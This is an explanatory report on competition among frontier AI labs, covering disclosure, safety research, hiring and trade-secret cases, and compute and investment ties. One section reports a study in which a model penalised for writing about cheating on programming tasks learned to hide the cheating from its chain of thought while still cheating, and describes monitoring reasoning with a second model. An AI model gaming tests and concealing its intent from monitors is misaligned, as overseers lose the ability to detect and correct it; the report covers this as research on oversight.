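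IBM scored 95, so a company can meet the stricter standard. But IBM sells to businesses and its models are well behind the frontier, so it has less to lose by describing how it makes them. The five Frontier Model Forum members in the index all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that big companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low score but see little reward for a high one. That fits the weak point in the argument for a race to the top, which is that customers reward only the safety they can see.

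Many of the indicators, such as water use, wouldn't help a rival build anything. The four on the model itself, which cover matters like its size, its design and whether it derives from another model, would be more useful to competitors. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and xAI earned none of those four points. Amazon, Google and OpenAI filed their own reports, so they presumably left the information out on purpose. The index also gives credit for information published elsewhere, so their system cards evidently didn't supply enough of it either.

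The companies were more forthcoming about test results, but often gave too little detail for others to repeat the tests. None adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions. A model trained on the questions will look better than it is, so without this information it is harder for rivals, customers and governments to tell which company is ahead.

### Why safety research is different

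A developer often has good selfish reasons to publish safety research. It improves the company's reputation and helps with hiring, because many researchers want to publish under their own names and might not join a lab that stopped them. Publishing can also benefit developers as a group, since a serious accident at one company could lead to lawsuits, regulation and public hostility for all of them, and a safeguard that only the most careful developer uses doesn't prevent an accident at the least careful one.

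But safety research can be commercially valuable too. In the same week as the transformer paper, researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published a way to train AI from human preferences. People watched two short clips of a simulated robot at a time and picked the one they preferred. A second model learned to predict their choices, and the researchers used its predictions to reward the robot. After about 900 comparisons, the robot had learned to do a backflip. The researchers, who included Dario Amodei, considered it a safety problem that some goals are hard to write down, and they saw this method as a way to give an AI such goals. OpenAI later used the same basic method to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT.

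A safety team today could easily be keeping something similar secret. A filter that catches more misuse while refusing fewer legitimate requests is a better product as well as a better safeguard, so its developer might reasonably prefer not to share it.

Developers have other reasons to hold work back. A detailed paper on how people get round a model's safeguards is also a set of instructions for doing so. Test questions about weapons may be dangerous in themselves, and a test becomes much less useful if its questions end up in training data. Lawyers may worry that a paper describing a flaw will later be used as evidence that the company knew about it. Even if none of these objections is decisive, getting a paper past the legal and press teams takes effort, and a busy researcher may not bother.

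Critics of this secrecy point out that it wastes time, because labs repeat one another's failed experiments and academics work on problems that a company solved a year ago. It also prevents outsiders from checking a developer's claim that it has a danger under control. The usual compromise is to share sensitive results privately with other labs, perhaps through the Frontier Model Forum, since a company's lawyers may approve that more readily than a public paper. But this leaves out academics and non-members such as xAI, and the forum's information-sharing agreement isn't fully public, so outsiders can't judge how much safety research is shared this way.

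Private sharing seems sensible for dangerous details but not for embarrassing results, which matter most to the people it would exclude. Stafford and colleagues advise holding back immature safety research, which is another reason for some delay but not for hiding a result because it makes a product look bad. No one knows how much safety research stays unpublished.

### The paper on written reasoning

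Researchers at rival labs still write papers together. In July 2025, about 40 people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, universities and non-profits published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Many models now write out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer a hard question. A second model can read those steps and flag, for example, a plan to cheat on a test.

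According to the paper, this works because models have to write things down to get through long problems and because, so far, they often state their intentions openly. Neither condition is guaranteed to last. OpenAI researchers had already found that a model penalised for writing about cheating on programming tasks learned to leave the cheating out of its written reasoning and often cheated anyway. Developers might also move to designs that reason in strings of numbers that nobody can read.

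The researchers asked developers to measure how well they can monitor their models' reasoning, publish the results in system cards and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. OpenAI did some of this in December 2025, when it published a set of tests and reported that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor. The paper probably deserves little of the credit, because OpenAI was already working on the subject and several of its researchers had signed it.

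Measurement is also the easier part of the request. A developer that rejected a faster design because nobody could read its reasoning would give up an advantage that a rival might then take. The paper offered no way to ensure that all developers would reject such a design together.

### The paper on AI that speeds up AI research

Bengio and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, signed that paper and another in September 2026. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies much of modern AI, also signed the second. In *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues (2026) consider what would happen if AI took over most of the work of improving AI. Only thousands of people do frontier AI research today. Once AI systems reach expert level, a developer could run enough copies to add the equivalent of millions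 more researchers, and these copies could help build better successors. The researchers call this an *intelligence explosion* if years of progress happen in months or less.

According to Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026), the researchers estimate that, if nothing gets in the way, progress could become ten times faster in about a year and a half, so that a year's advances would take about five weeks. But training a large model takes three months or more, so that pace would require either much shorter training runs or big improvements that don't need a new one. Computing power might also run short, and each further improvement might be harder to find. The researchers themselves say that such an explosion in progress is far from certain, as Olson reports in *“Window for action may close” if AI begins improving itself* (2026).

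The paper matters for competition because an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, which would make a close race much more dangerous.

Chan and colleagues address their recommendations to governments, though developers would have to carry many of them out. They want companies to report how much of their research is done by AI, how fast their models are improving and whether AI takes part in high-stakes research decisions. They also want auditors inside the companies, similar to the inspectors American regulators place in banks and nuclear plants. They propose a limit on how much more capable models may become in a given period, and a means of shutting down dangerous experiments. They warn that a government could abuse badly designed rules to slow every company except the one it favours.

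Companies had already begun acting on two of these ideas. Anthropic had published an estimate that AI did 26% of its research and development work in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March, and the paper relies on that figure. Anthropic and OpenAI had also agreed to let independent evaluators examine their models, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*. The paper supported these changes, but there is no clear sign yet that it caused any new ones. It also does not commit OpenAI or Anthropic to anything, since its authors wrote in a personal capacity, as Stan notes in *The window for action may close* (2026).

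## Hiring, departures and trade secrets

A lab's rivals can learn about an unpublished method by hiring someone who worked on it. Most of the leading American labs have their main offices in or near San Francisco, so a researcher can often change employers without moving. Trade-secret law limits what she may take with her, and her contract may limit how soon she can start.

### What an employee can take

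Suppose a researcher spends four months working out why her lab's training runs fail above a certain size. The cause is an odd interaction between the data and one numerical setting, and the lab never publishes it. She then leaves for a rival, returning her laptop and copying nothing. A few weeks into the new job, a colleague suggests the same setting and she advises against it, which may save her new employer four months of work.

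It is hard to say whether she has done anything wrong. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. *Misappropriation* means acquiring a secret by improper means, or disclosing or using it without permission. Some courts have accepted that knowledge of what doesn't work can be a trade secret, and it is no defence that she kept it only in her memory. But her general skill belongs to her, including her sense of which experiments are a waste of time. Even if her remark was misappropriation, her old employer would probably never hear of it.

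| What she brings | Usual position in California |
|---|---|
| General skill and experience | She may use it anywhere |
| Published or widely known methods | Anyone may use them, unless a patent covers them |
| Unpublished details that she remembers | These may be trade secrets, even if she never wrote them down |
| Copied code or documents | Usually a breach of contract, and misappropriation if they contain secrets |

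An owner can lose trade secret protection by being careless with the secret. In January 2026 a judge dismissed a woman's claim that OpenAI had taken ideas she developed in its public AI tool, because by typing them in she had shared them with a company that had no duty to keep them confidential. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* warns that one employee's use of a personal account could undermine an employer's claim in the same way.

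In many American states, an employer can also use a *non-compete clause*, which bars a departing employee from working for a competitor for a set period. California has refused to enforce nearly all such clauses since 1872. Its courts also reject the theory of *inevitable disclosure*, which holds that someone in a sufficiently similar new job is bound to use her old employer's secrets. The courts think this theory would turn ordinary employment contracts into non-competes, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden. A lab in San Francisco therefore generally can't stop a researcher from leaving on Friday and starting at a rival on Monday. It has to wait for evidence that someone is misusing its secrets or is about to.

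In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), the economists Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer found that college-educated men in the computer industry changed employers more often in Silicon Valley than in computer clusters outside California. Rates elsewhere in California were similarly high, which suggests that state law is part of the reason.

Google DeepMind is based in London, and English courts will enforce a non-compete if it is no wider than the employer reasonably needs. In April 2025 Business Insider reported, citing former employees, that DeepMind held some of its British staff to non-competes of six months, and some senior researchers to a year. It paid people during this time, but a year is long enough for much of what a researcher knows about current models to go out of date. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that someone at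 DeepMind contacted him every week in despair about notice periods and non-competes. DeepMind replied that its contracts were in line with the market and that it used non-competes selectively.

### xAI and Apple against OpenAI

xAI's trade-secret case against OpenAI, which is separate from Musk's suit over OpenAI's structure, shows how much a former employer in California has to prove. Eight engineers and executives left xAI for OpenAI in the summer of 2025. xAI alleged that one of them, Xuechen Li, had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that another had copied code to his own device. Li denies wrongdoing. xAI also pointed out that several of them had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

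Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. She wrote that the complaint "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI," only to eight people who had left xAI at around the same time, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026). xAI had not alleged that OpenAI received the files, built anything with them or made its job offers depend on them. A court order that xAI had won earlier also weakened its case. The order kept Li out of OpenAI until he no longer had any xAI material, and OpenAI then withdrew his job offer. Beck Reed Riden notes that because Li never started work, there was no basis for inferring that OpenAI had used anything he took.

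xAI's second attempt relied partly on a presentation that Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. Lin dismissed the case for good on 15 June. Employers routinely ask candidates about their previous work, she wrote, and a ruling for xAI could make them liable whenever they did so, according to The Next Web's *Musk’s trade secret case against OpenAI is dead* (2026). She found that the complaint described, at most, a company passively receiving information, which isn't misappropriation, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*, reports.

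xAI has appealed. Its August brief, which MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026) summarises, argues that the decision gives bad actors a "roadmap" for evading liability. The latest ruling in the case came on 30 September and went xAI's way. The court refused to make it pay $1 million towards OpenAI's legal fees, because its allegations had fallen short but weren't "objectively specious", in the words of Konnath (2026), in *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit*.

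Even if xAI wins its appeal, it would still have to prove that OpenAI misused its secrets, which is unusually difficult with AI. In a 2019 case, the self-driving car company WeRide persuaded a court that a former executive's start-up had probably used its code. The start-up had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after an employee left WeRide, and it had put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof. Language models may not provide such clues, because labs release better models every few weeks anyway and a model's answers rarely reveal which training method produced them.

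Apple has done better in its own suit against OpenAI, filed in July 2026. Apple is not a leading model developer, and the alleged secrets concern consumer devices, which OpenAI plans to sell. Unlike Li, the two former Apple employees it sued did go to work for OpenAI, one as its hardware chief. In October the judge said he was "highly likely" to grant an injunction. OpenAI then promised not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues, and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI vows not to use trade secrets allegedly taken from Apple*.

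OpenAI denies Apple's claims and countersued on 27 November. It says an employee spent six months at OpenAI, took confidential files about an unreleased device and went back to Apple. Republic World's *OpenAI Countersues Apple for Stealing Trade Secrets* reports that Apple denies using him to obtain OpenAI's secrets. OpenAI also accuses Apple of pressuring suppliers the two companies share, and of using its employment practices to "trap" people who leave, according to Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* (2026).

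### Bidding for researchers

If a lab can't hold its staff to a non-compete, it has to pay them enough to stay. Keeping staff became very expensive in 2025, when Mark Zuckerberg personally led a campaign to recruit researchers for a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Many of the pay figures that circulated at the time were rumours.

| Figure | Where it comes from | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Meta bought 49% of Scale AI, a data company, for about $14.3 billion, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang | The two companies confirmed the investment | Confirmed |
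| 11 recruits, seven of them from OpenAI | A memo by Zuckerberg that the press published | Confirmed |
| Signing bonuses of $100 million | Sam Altman, on a podcast | Disputed: Meta's technology chief said that only a few leaders got offers of that size, and not as signing bonuses |
| An offer of up to $1.5 billion over six years to one engineer | The Wall Street Journal, from unnamed sources | Disputed: Meta called the description inaccurate |

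There is little good data on how many people move between labs. The best-known estimate comes from SignalFire, a venture capital firm, which used its own career-tracking data to calculate in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to make the opposite move. That ratio predates much of both companies' growth, so it isn't a reliable description of 2026.

Court records and named departures are firmer evidence, though they cover only a few companies. OpenAI has told a court that 400 people have left Apple to join it. Apple's lawyer used the same number in October when he said OpenAI had "a few bad apples" rather than 400. All 11 of Musk's co-founders at xAI had left by June 2026, according to The Next Web. In January, the technology chief and another co-founder of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up founded by former OpenAI staff, returned to OpenAI. Hiring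 was evidently still intense in 2026, but these cases can't show whether people were moving more often than in 2025.

It would almost certainly be illegal for the labs to agree not to recruit from one another, though doing so might save them all money. In 2010 the US Justice Department accused Google, Apple, Intel, Adobe, Intuit and Pixar of making similar agreements. Pairs of these companies had promised not to cold-call each other's employees, which took away one of the main ways skilled people hear about better jobs. The companies settled without paying a fine and accepted a five-year ban on agreements to restrict recruiting. Four of them later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit on behalf of about 64,000 workers.

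The settlement allowed limits on recruiting that were reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. Two labs that lend each other staff for a safety study could probably agree not to recruit those people during the study. A general promise not to recruit from each other's safety teams would be much riskier, even with a good motive.

### Hiring a start-up's leaders

A large company that wants a whole team can use a *licence-and-hire deal* instead of buying a start-up. It hires the start-up's leaders and some of its researchers, and pays the start-up for a licence to use its technology. The start-up's investors get much of the money, and what remains of the company carries on under new management.

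In August 2024, Google rehired Noam Shazeer, who had co-written the transformer paper there and left in 2021, frustrated that Google wouldn't release a chatbot he had helped build. He had since co-founded Character.AI, a chatbot company. Google also hired his co-founder and about 30 of the company's roughly 130 employees, and took a non-exclusive licence to its models. It reportedly paid $2.7 billion, which covered the licence and bought out Character.AI's investors. In July 2025, Google made a similar deal with Windsurf, which makes programming tools, for a reported $2.4 billion. OpenAI had been trying to buy Windsurf outright.

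Regulators have to decide whether a deal like this is really a merger. American law requires companies to report large acquisitions before completing them and then wait, usually for 30 days, while officials consider whether the deal would harm competition. Companies generally don't have to report job offers and a non-exclusive licence. In May 2025 Bloomberg reported that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid a review. Britain's competition authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's similar deal with Inflection, another chatbot company, counted as a merger, but cleared it because Inflection was a weak competitor.

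In the Oxford race model, absorbing a competitor usually makes AI development safer because fewer teams are racing. But someone still has to look after the product the start-up leaves behind. Character.AI kept running its chatbots after its founders left, and several families sued the company and Google over harm to teenagers who had used the chatbots.

### How departures affect safety

People who change jobs take safety methods with them as well as commercial knowledge. Jan Leike was at DeepMind in 2017 when he co-wrote the joint paper on learning from human preferences. He later helped apply the method to language models at OpenAI, and in 2024 he joined Anthropic, bringing his expertise to a third lab without requiring a sharing agreement. Norms can spread in the same way, since someone who has seen a lab delay a launch after a bad test result may expect their next employer to do so too.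 This is plausible but hard to measure, and bad habits presumably spread just as easily.

New recruits also bring knowledge of how to make models more capable, and a fair idea of how far ahead their old employer is. A lab that hires from the leader may therefore narrow the gap. In the Oxford model, a narrower gap lowers the level of safety the leader can maintain without losing its lead.

Leike's move to Anthropic also disrupted research at OpenAI. He and Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, had led a team that OpenAI set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had already secured. Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Within days, OpenAI broke up the team, ending the programme in its first year, and the remaining members moved to other groups.

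Employees can reward a careful lab by choosing to work there. They can do this better than customers because they can see how long a test took and whether managers ignored the result. Jacob Coxon, who worked on the first and largest stage of model training, left OpenAI for Anthropic in early 2026, partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. On 8 September he resigned from Anthropic too. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X, in a post quoted in Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*.

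Coxon thought Anthropic's safety efforts were sincere but had concluded that no company could build AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, which relays a Wall Street Journal interview. If he is right, researchers can't solve the problem by moving to the most careful lab. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

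Bilal Chughtai, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind in London, announced his resignation on 14 September. He had worked there until July, according to Mediafax's *IA „ne-ar putea ucide pe toți* (2026). He wrote that AI might kill everyone and that companies needed to coordinate to avoid "this manic race", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Google researcher says AI may 'kill us all' in exit post*. DNA India's *AI can kill us all* (2026) reports that his colleague Josh Engels had recently left for METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI models, after turning down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI.

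These resignations got a lot of attention, but there is little evidence that they changed what any company did. Dario Amodei called for slower development the weekend after Coxon's post, but he and other Anthropic executives had given similar warnings before. Coxon accepted that his leaving wouldn't slow the race. He urged other researchers to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*.

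Alex Turner, another DeepMind safety researcher, says he spent months pressing Google for stronger restrictions on military use of its AI. About 600 employees reportedly opposed a deal with the Pentagon. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *I Couldn't Stay In Good Conscience* that Google signed it anyway and Turner left. Google had given way in 2018, when thousands of employees objected to an earlier Pentagon project and about a dozen resigned.

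The clearest case of employees succeeding by threatening to leave was at OpenAI in November 2023. After the board fired Sam Altman, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them all jobs. He was back within days. But the employees had defeated the non-profit board that was supposed to hold Altman to account, and they weren't asking for more caution. Their threat worked because nearly everyone joined it and they could start elsewhere immediately. Researchers in London with year-long non-competes would find it harder to make the same threat.

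A single resignation can make a lab less careful by removing someone who would have objected to the next decision. People who stay can sign open letters, as employees of several labs have done, but they risk their careers if they go further. Leaving hasn't always freed people to speak. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened in its exit paperwork to take back shares that former employees had already earned if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped this after the news site Vox revealed it. A California law in force since January 2026 protects some employees of frontier developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to their managers. It doesn't give someone who quits a general right to publish a lab's confidential test results, so resignation posts tend to warn of risks without giving much evidence.

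## Chips, cloud services and model access bought from rivals

A leading AI lab probably rents many of its chips from a competitor. Anthropic rents computing power from Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, all of which have models that compete with Claude. Labs also buy access to one another's models. A seller could in principle cut off a rival's access to chips or models, though long contracts make this much harder with chips.

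### Why labs rent from competitors

A large data centre needs land, a connection to the power grid and tens of thousands of chips, and it can take years to build. Google, Amazon and Microsoft already had many when ChatGPT came out, because they had spent more than a decade building them for their own services and their cloud customers. Google also designs AI chips called TPUs (tensor processing units), and Amazon designs AI chips called Trainium. A young lab that built everything itself would have had little computing power to train its models until its own data centres and chips were ready.

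Even labs that rent compute have to plan well ahead. Anthropic credits its recent rise in revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. Its customers still want more than it can serve. In the first half of 2026, at most 27% of its compute spending went to serving them, and most of the rest went to training, research and its own use of Claude. A shortage of chips therefore slows both sales and research, presumably including safety research.

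Selling to a rival makes sense for a cloud company if the rival could buy elsewhere. If Google turned Anthropic away, Anthropic would rent more from Amazon, and Google would lose revenue but still face the same competitor. Designing a chip also costs about the same however many Google makes, so outside customers help pay for the chips that run Gemini.

Anthropic has tried to become less dependent on any one supplier. Its software can move work between Trainium, TPUs and chips from Nvidia and AMD. UA.News' *Anthropic commits up to $567 billion for computing capacity* describes a programme the company has begun, Anthropic Direct, in which outside partners provide the buildings and electricity and Anthropic leases the computing capacity itself. The programme avoids Google's cloud, but Anthropic still relies partly on Google because some of the equipment it has leased consists of TPUs.

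### Google and Anthropic, step by step

Google had invested about $23 billion in Anthropic before the company's IPO and bought roughly $10 billion more in shares alongside it. Google now owns 13.4% of Anthropic, slightly less than earlier filings implied. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, calculates that this stake was worth about $147 billion at the offer price.

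Google has also promised Anthropic money, originally up to $20 billion, that it can request until December 2030. Google's purchase at the IPO should have reduced that limit to about $10 billion. Anthropic gets the money only if it meets revenue targets and certain conditions in its compute agreements with other companies, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. The terms Zinner found add up to $30 billion, but Fortune (2026) described Google's pledge as up to $40 billion, with $10 billion paid immediately. It isn't clear why the figures differ.

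Anthropic signed a cloud contract with Google in March 2026. By November, its minimum commitment stood at $121.3 billion, payable between April 2026 and July 2033. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, calculates that this is about $16.5 billion a year. If Anthropic uses less than the minimum, it must pay the difference, subject to some adjustments. It can cancel only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach.

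Google designs its TPU chips with Broadcom, a chip company, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co. makes them. Companies usually describe very large orders by the electricity the chips will draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In October 2025 Anthropic announced plans to use up to a million TPUs, or more than a gigawatt, during 2026. In April 2026 it announced a further agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" from 2027 (Anthropic, 2026).

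When Anthropic announced its multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom, it didn't specify the number of gigawatts. ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* gives 3.5, citing CNBC, while Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* gives five. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity that Google and others will deliver between 2028 and 2031. It leaves this sum out of its table of contractual obligations because the price depends on how much capacity the suppliers deliver and on what terms.

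Anthropic's payments become revenue for Google as each block of capacity comes into use. Google also earns money by reselling Claude. When a company buys Claude through its Google Cloud account, Google bills the company, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Sales of this kind through Google, Amazon and Microsoft made up about 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Reuters calculated in *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) that the platforms kept about 16 cents of each dollar in 2025.

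### Circular financing

Critics call arrangements like this *circular* because the investor's money comes back to it as sales. In the simplest case, a cloud company buys $10 billion of shares in a lab, and the lab spends $8 billion of that money on the company's cloud services. The company keeps its shares and reports $8 billion of revenue that it funded itself.

The worry that Anthropic depends on investors to pay for its compute was fair in early 2025, when it spent twice its revenue on compute and investors had to cover the difference. It is weaker now, because in the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic took in $16.96 billion and spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure. Google's total investment of about $33 billion would cover only a little over a quarter of what Anthropic owes Google, so most of the money has to come from customers or other investors.

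Amazon has lent Anthropic $6.2 billion without interest. When the loan matures, Amazon can choose to recover it by paying Anthropic less under their commercial agreements. Google has guaranteed up to $44 billion of rent on data centres it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion in September 2025 (Dina, 2026, *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*). These guarantees help Google sell TPUs, but it would have to pay out on them just when demand was falling.

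Anthropic's investors can also report large profits without receiving any cash, as Alphabet did when it reported a $117 billion gain on its private stake. Lee Hepner, a critic of these arrangements, argues that one disappointment about AI could therefore lower the value of the labs, cloud companies and chipmakers at once. *IPO Anthropic обнажило финансовую зависимость технологических гигантов друг от друга* (2026), which summarises his argument, adds that such ties may weaken price competition but don't prove that the companies are avoiding it.

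### The main ties at the end of 2026

Announcements about compute often describe plans that aren't binding. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI. The following February, Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion instead. Even a signed contract may let either side leave, so the table separates firm commitments from the rest. The Anthropic figures come from Lichtenberg, Sean and Zinner. The OpenAI figures come from the companies' announcements in 2025 and 2026, except for Oracle's price, which The Wall Street Journal reported.

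| Companies | Signed or completed | Conditional, cancellable or only intended |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Anthropic | 13.4% stake; at least $121.3 billion of cloud spending to July 2033 | Further financing; $125–150 billion of TPU capacity for 2028–2031 |
| Amazon and Anthropic | 14.6% stake; at least $110 billion of cloud spending to April 2036 | Up to $15 billion of financing, as Anthropic meets compute milestones |
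| Microsoft, Nvidia and Anthropic | Both own shares; at least $44.9 billion of spending with Microsoft to mid-2033 | Anthropic can cancel capacity that Microsoft fails to deliver |
| SpaceX and Anthropic | Supply contracts running into 2029 | Up to $120.5 billion, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | About 27% stake as of October 2025; $250 billion of cloud spending | |
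| Amazon and OpenAI | $38 billion of cloud spending over seven years, later extended by $100 billion over eight; $15 billion of shares | Another $35 billion of shares |
| Oracle and OpenAI | 4.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity, reportedly worth $300 billion over about five years | Payments depend on Oracle building it |
| Google and OpenAI | Cloud services since 2025, at an undisclosed price | OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs |

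According to Parekh's *AI: Google's TPU Moment* (2026), OpenAI said in October 2026 that it planned to buy TPUs, the same week that Oracle became the first large cloud company outside Google to offer them. If the purchase goes ahead, Google will supply chips to both of its closest competitors.

The SpaceX deal is the easiest to end. Anthropic will pay SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity. Either company can end the deal after the initial periods expire in January and March 2027. This lets Anthropic leave if it finds cheaper chips, but it also lets SpaceX, which owns Grok, withdraw a large supply of compute from a competitor within three months.

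### What regulators found

In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff published a report a year later on three of them: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff found several terms that could matter for competition:

- *Control rights*: the cloud companies had obtained rights to be consulted on some of the labs' decisions or to have a say in them, as well as shares and a claim on revenue. The extent varied between partnerships.
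- *Exclusivity*: some terms limited a lab's freedom to use other clouds or to offer its models through them.
- *Sensitive information*: a cloud company could learn technical and business details about its partner that other competitors couldn't get.
- *Spending commitments*: the labs had to spend a large part of the money they received on their investor's own cloud.

The staff warned that these terms could make it expensive for labs to switch suppliers and harder for other developers to get chips and engineers. They did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, and they kept many details confidential. Two of the five commissioners objected to the discussion of possible harms. One of them, Andrew Ferguson, became the agency's chairman three days after the report came out.

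Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) considered whether three AI partnerships counted as mergers it could review, but did not settle whether they harmed competition. It can review a partnership as a merger only if one company gains at least "material influence" over the other and the businesses are large enough in Britain. In September 2024 it dropped its inquiry into Amazon and Anthropic because Anthropic's British business was too small. Two months later it found that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. In March 2025 it found no new merger to review between Microsoft and OpenAI, because it thought Microsoft had had material influence since 2019 but had not gone on to gain control. The CMA said this decision did not mean the partnership raised no competition concerns.

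Microsoft gave up its position as OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in January 2025 and its right of first refusal over new capacity that October. OpenAI and Anthropic now both buy from several competing clouds, so the FTC's concern about exclusivity looks less pressing than it did. The US Justice Department had wanted the court in its internet search case to make Google sell its stake in Anthropic, but it dropped the idea in March 2025.

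The investors have become more entangled, and Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia now each own part of both OpenAI and Anthropic. Google and Amazon have together invested roughly $51 billion in Anthropic, more than double the total FTC staff counted across all three partnerships. Lichtenberg reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the agency when it began the study, recently said these stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators. The FTC is investigating Anthropic again, this time over safety, in an inquiry separate from the partnership study. Curi (2026), in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, reports that the agency wants testimony from executives.

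Anthropic's listing has made some terms of its deals with rivals public. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic named antitrust scrutiny of its cloud partnerships as a risk to its business. OpenAI hasn't published a comparable filing.

### Access to a rival's models

A lab can also buy access to a rival's model through its API, like any other customer. OpenAI's standard terms forbid customers to use its models' outputs to develop competing models, Anthropic's bar them from using Claude to build competing products or train competing models, and Google's include a similar rule. These clauses make adversarial distillation a breach of contract.

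It is less clear what else the terms cover. A programmer at one lab might ask a rival's model to fix a bug in her training software. She hasn't trained anything on its answer, but it has helped her build a competing product. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude partly over this kind of use. Anthropic said that OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that labs routinely evaluate one another's models, and pointed out that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would keep access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

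AI developers can also cut off customers that a rival owns or might buy. In June 2025, when OpenAI was reportedly about to buy the programming tool Windsurf, Anthropic withdrew most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude with less than a week's notice. Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of compute and wanted to save it for lasting partners. OpenAI's purchase fell through, Google hired Windsurf's leaders, and another start-up bought what remained of the company. Anthropic then restored Windsurf's access.

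OpenAI made a similar decision in August 2026, after SpaceX bought Cursor, a programming tool that lets users choose between several developers' models. OpenAI announced that it intended to end Cursor's access to its models and proposed 12 November as the date, which gave Cursor about eleven weeks to prepare.

These cut-offs were much quicker than any that Google or Amazon could impose under their compute contracts with Anthropic. They were also less damaging, because Windsurf's users could still connect their own Anthropic accounts and a tool such as Cursor can offer other models. A lab that lost a large part of its chips would struggle to serve its customers at all.

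A lab may have a good commercial reason to refuse a rival access to its model, but a broad refusal can also make it harder for others to discover that the model is dangerous. Anthropic's exception for safety evaluations is therefore important, though Anthropic decides how much access to give.

### Do suppliers influence how a lab behaves?

Suppliers could put pressure on Anthropic by favouring their own models, putting their own needs first when chips are scarce, or making further financing harder to get. Anthropic has warned investors that relying on a few partners could create conflicts of interest and affect its access to compute.

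Neither Amazon's nor Google's shares in Anthropic carry votes, and Amazon has no seat on Anthropic's board and no observer at its meetings, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO: Alphabet Set To Become Largest Shareholder, Amazon Among Biggest Backers*. The main cloud contracts run for years, which limits both the suppliers' leverage and Anthropic's freedom. If Google or Amazon used that leverage, it would also be hurting a company in which it owns a stake worth more than $100 billion.

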